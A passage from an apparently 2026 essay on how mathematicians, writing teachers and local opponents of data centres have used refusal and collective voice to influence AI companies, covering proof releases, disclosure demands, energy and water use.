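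A week later OpenAI released over 700 files of mathematical documents. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), founded in September by mathematicians alarmed at the industry's influence, thought OpenAI had ignored the group's central request. AHM (2026) called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. At the end of the month AGMAI was still pressing OpenAI, now over results it had held back while converting the proofs into a form a computer can check. OpenAI had finished the conversion by then. theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on a social network for mathematicians, quotes AGMAI's view that "there is no scientific reason for delaying the release any further".

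The declaration led OpenAI to consult mathematicians it had previously surprised. But OpenAI and Anthropic kept producing proofs of major open problems in October and November, despite being asked to stop.

Refusal played at most a supporting part in this. The declaration was voice from people at the top of their field, at least one of whom had worked closely with the company. The association launched at around the same time, and more than half of its members refuse to use AI at all, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA menace la pratique scientifique, déplorent des milliers de mathématiciens* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French news article. OpenAI may have been keener to talk to moderate critics because others were calling for a complete break. That would fit Hirschman's view that the possibility of exit strengthens voice, but nobody outside the company knows whether it happened.

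In the same week as the declaration, OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship of a mathematics event at the California Institute of Technology after researchers there criticised it. This was not the outcome the critics wanted. Meta had likewise ended its contract with Sama after bad publicity.

Mathematicians may have more bargaining power over what happens after a proof appears. The medallists argue that ideas conceived by AI would "never become fully alive" unless willing mathematicians developed them and passed them on. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections "will not age well", but he expects that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what AI systems produce. Mathematicians could refuse to do that work. But a company that mainly wants to show that its model can solve hard problems needs only a computer-checked proof, and can leave others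 to interpret it.

Most organised efforts among mathematicians still favour engagement. In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends sustained partnerships with industry and government agencies, guided by the mathematical community.

### Norms that protect people who refuse

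Other professions have used norms to defend people's right to choose whether to use AI. American writing teachers overwhelmingly passed a resolution at their annual convention in Cleveland that teachers and students should have the right to make "their own informed choices" about generative AI in writing classes. AcademicJobs reports that the resolution also encourages teachers to offer assignments that don't require AI, so that students who refuse to use it can stay involved in the class.

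The resolution could affect AI companies indirectly, though it contains no demands on them. If students can pass a course without a chatbot, a university has less need to buy one and can more credibly threaten to switch suppliers. The size of this effect depends on how many people opt out, and most may not, judging by how many researchers already use AI.

### Electricity, water and data labour

The mathematicians' campaign did little to advance the environmental or labour objections. Le Fil IA reports that the board of the French mathematical society listed energy use and environmental impact among its complaints. The demands the profession later made to OpenAI through AGMAI, however, concerned attribution, access and human understanding.

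One of those demands could still help. AGMAI wants companies to publish the computing time and estimated cost behind each result, and to say how many comparable problems their models failed to solve. OpenAI had already said in August that the tokens for its ten solutions would cost around $2,000. Even if all of that went on electricity at 10 cents per kWh, it would buy 20,000 kWh, about as much as two American homes use in a year. The tokens probably used much less, because the price also has to cover chips and buildings. But the $2,000 covers only the computing for the ten solved problems, and the number of failures would show how much more the company had spent.

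Companies have disclosed a little more about their footprints since 2025, but there is no sign that professionals' refusal was the reason. Google's figures for Gemini describe prompts from May 2025, before either the Dutch academics or the educators published their letters. Broader criticism of AI's energy use may have encouraged Google to publish, and so may the chance to replace an embarrassingly high estimate with a lower measured figure. Buyers and regulators could ask for the figures still missing, such as those for agents and for water use at power stations.

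Local opponents of data centres have had more direct power. A water authority can tell a developer that there isn't enough water, and a court can decide whether a company needed a permit for its gas turbines. Companies can't solve either problem by finding another customer. Professionals have contributed to these disputes mostly as experts. Researchers studied the air in Memphis, for example, and Ren advised Vermont's legislators on water. Using ChatGPT to draft their evidence would not have made it less useful to residents.
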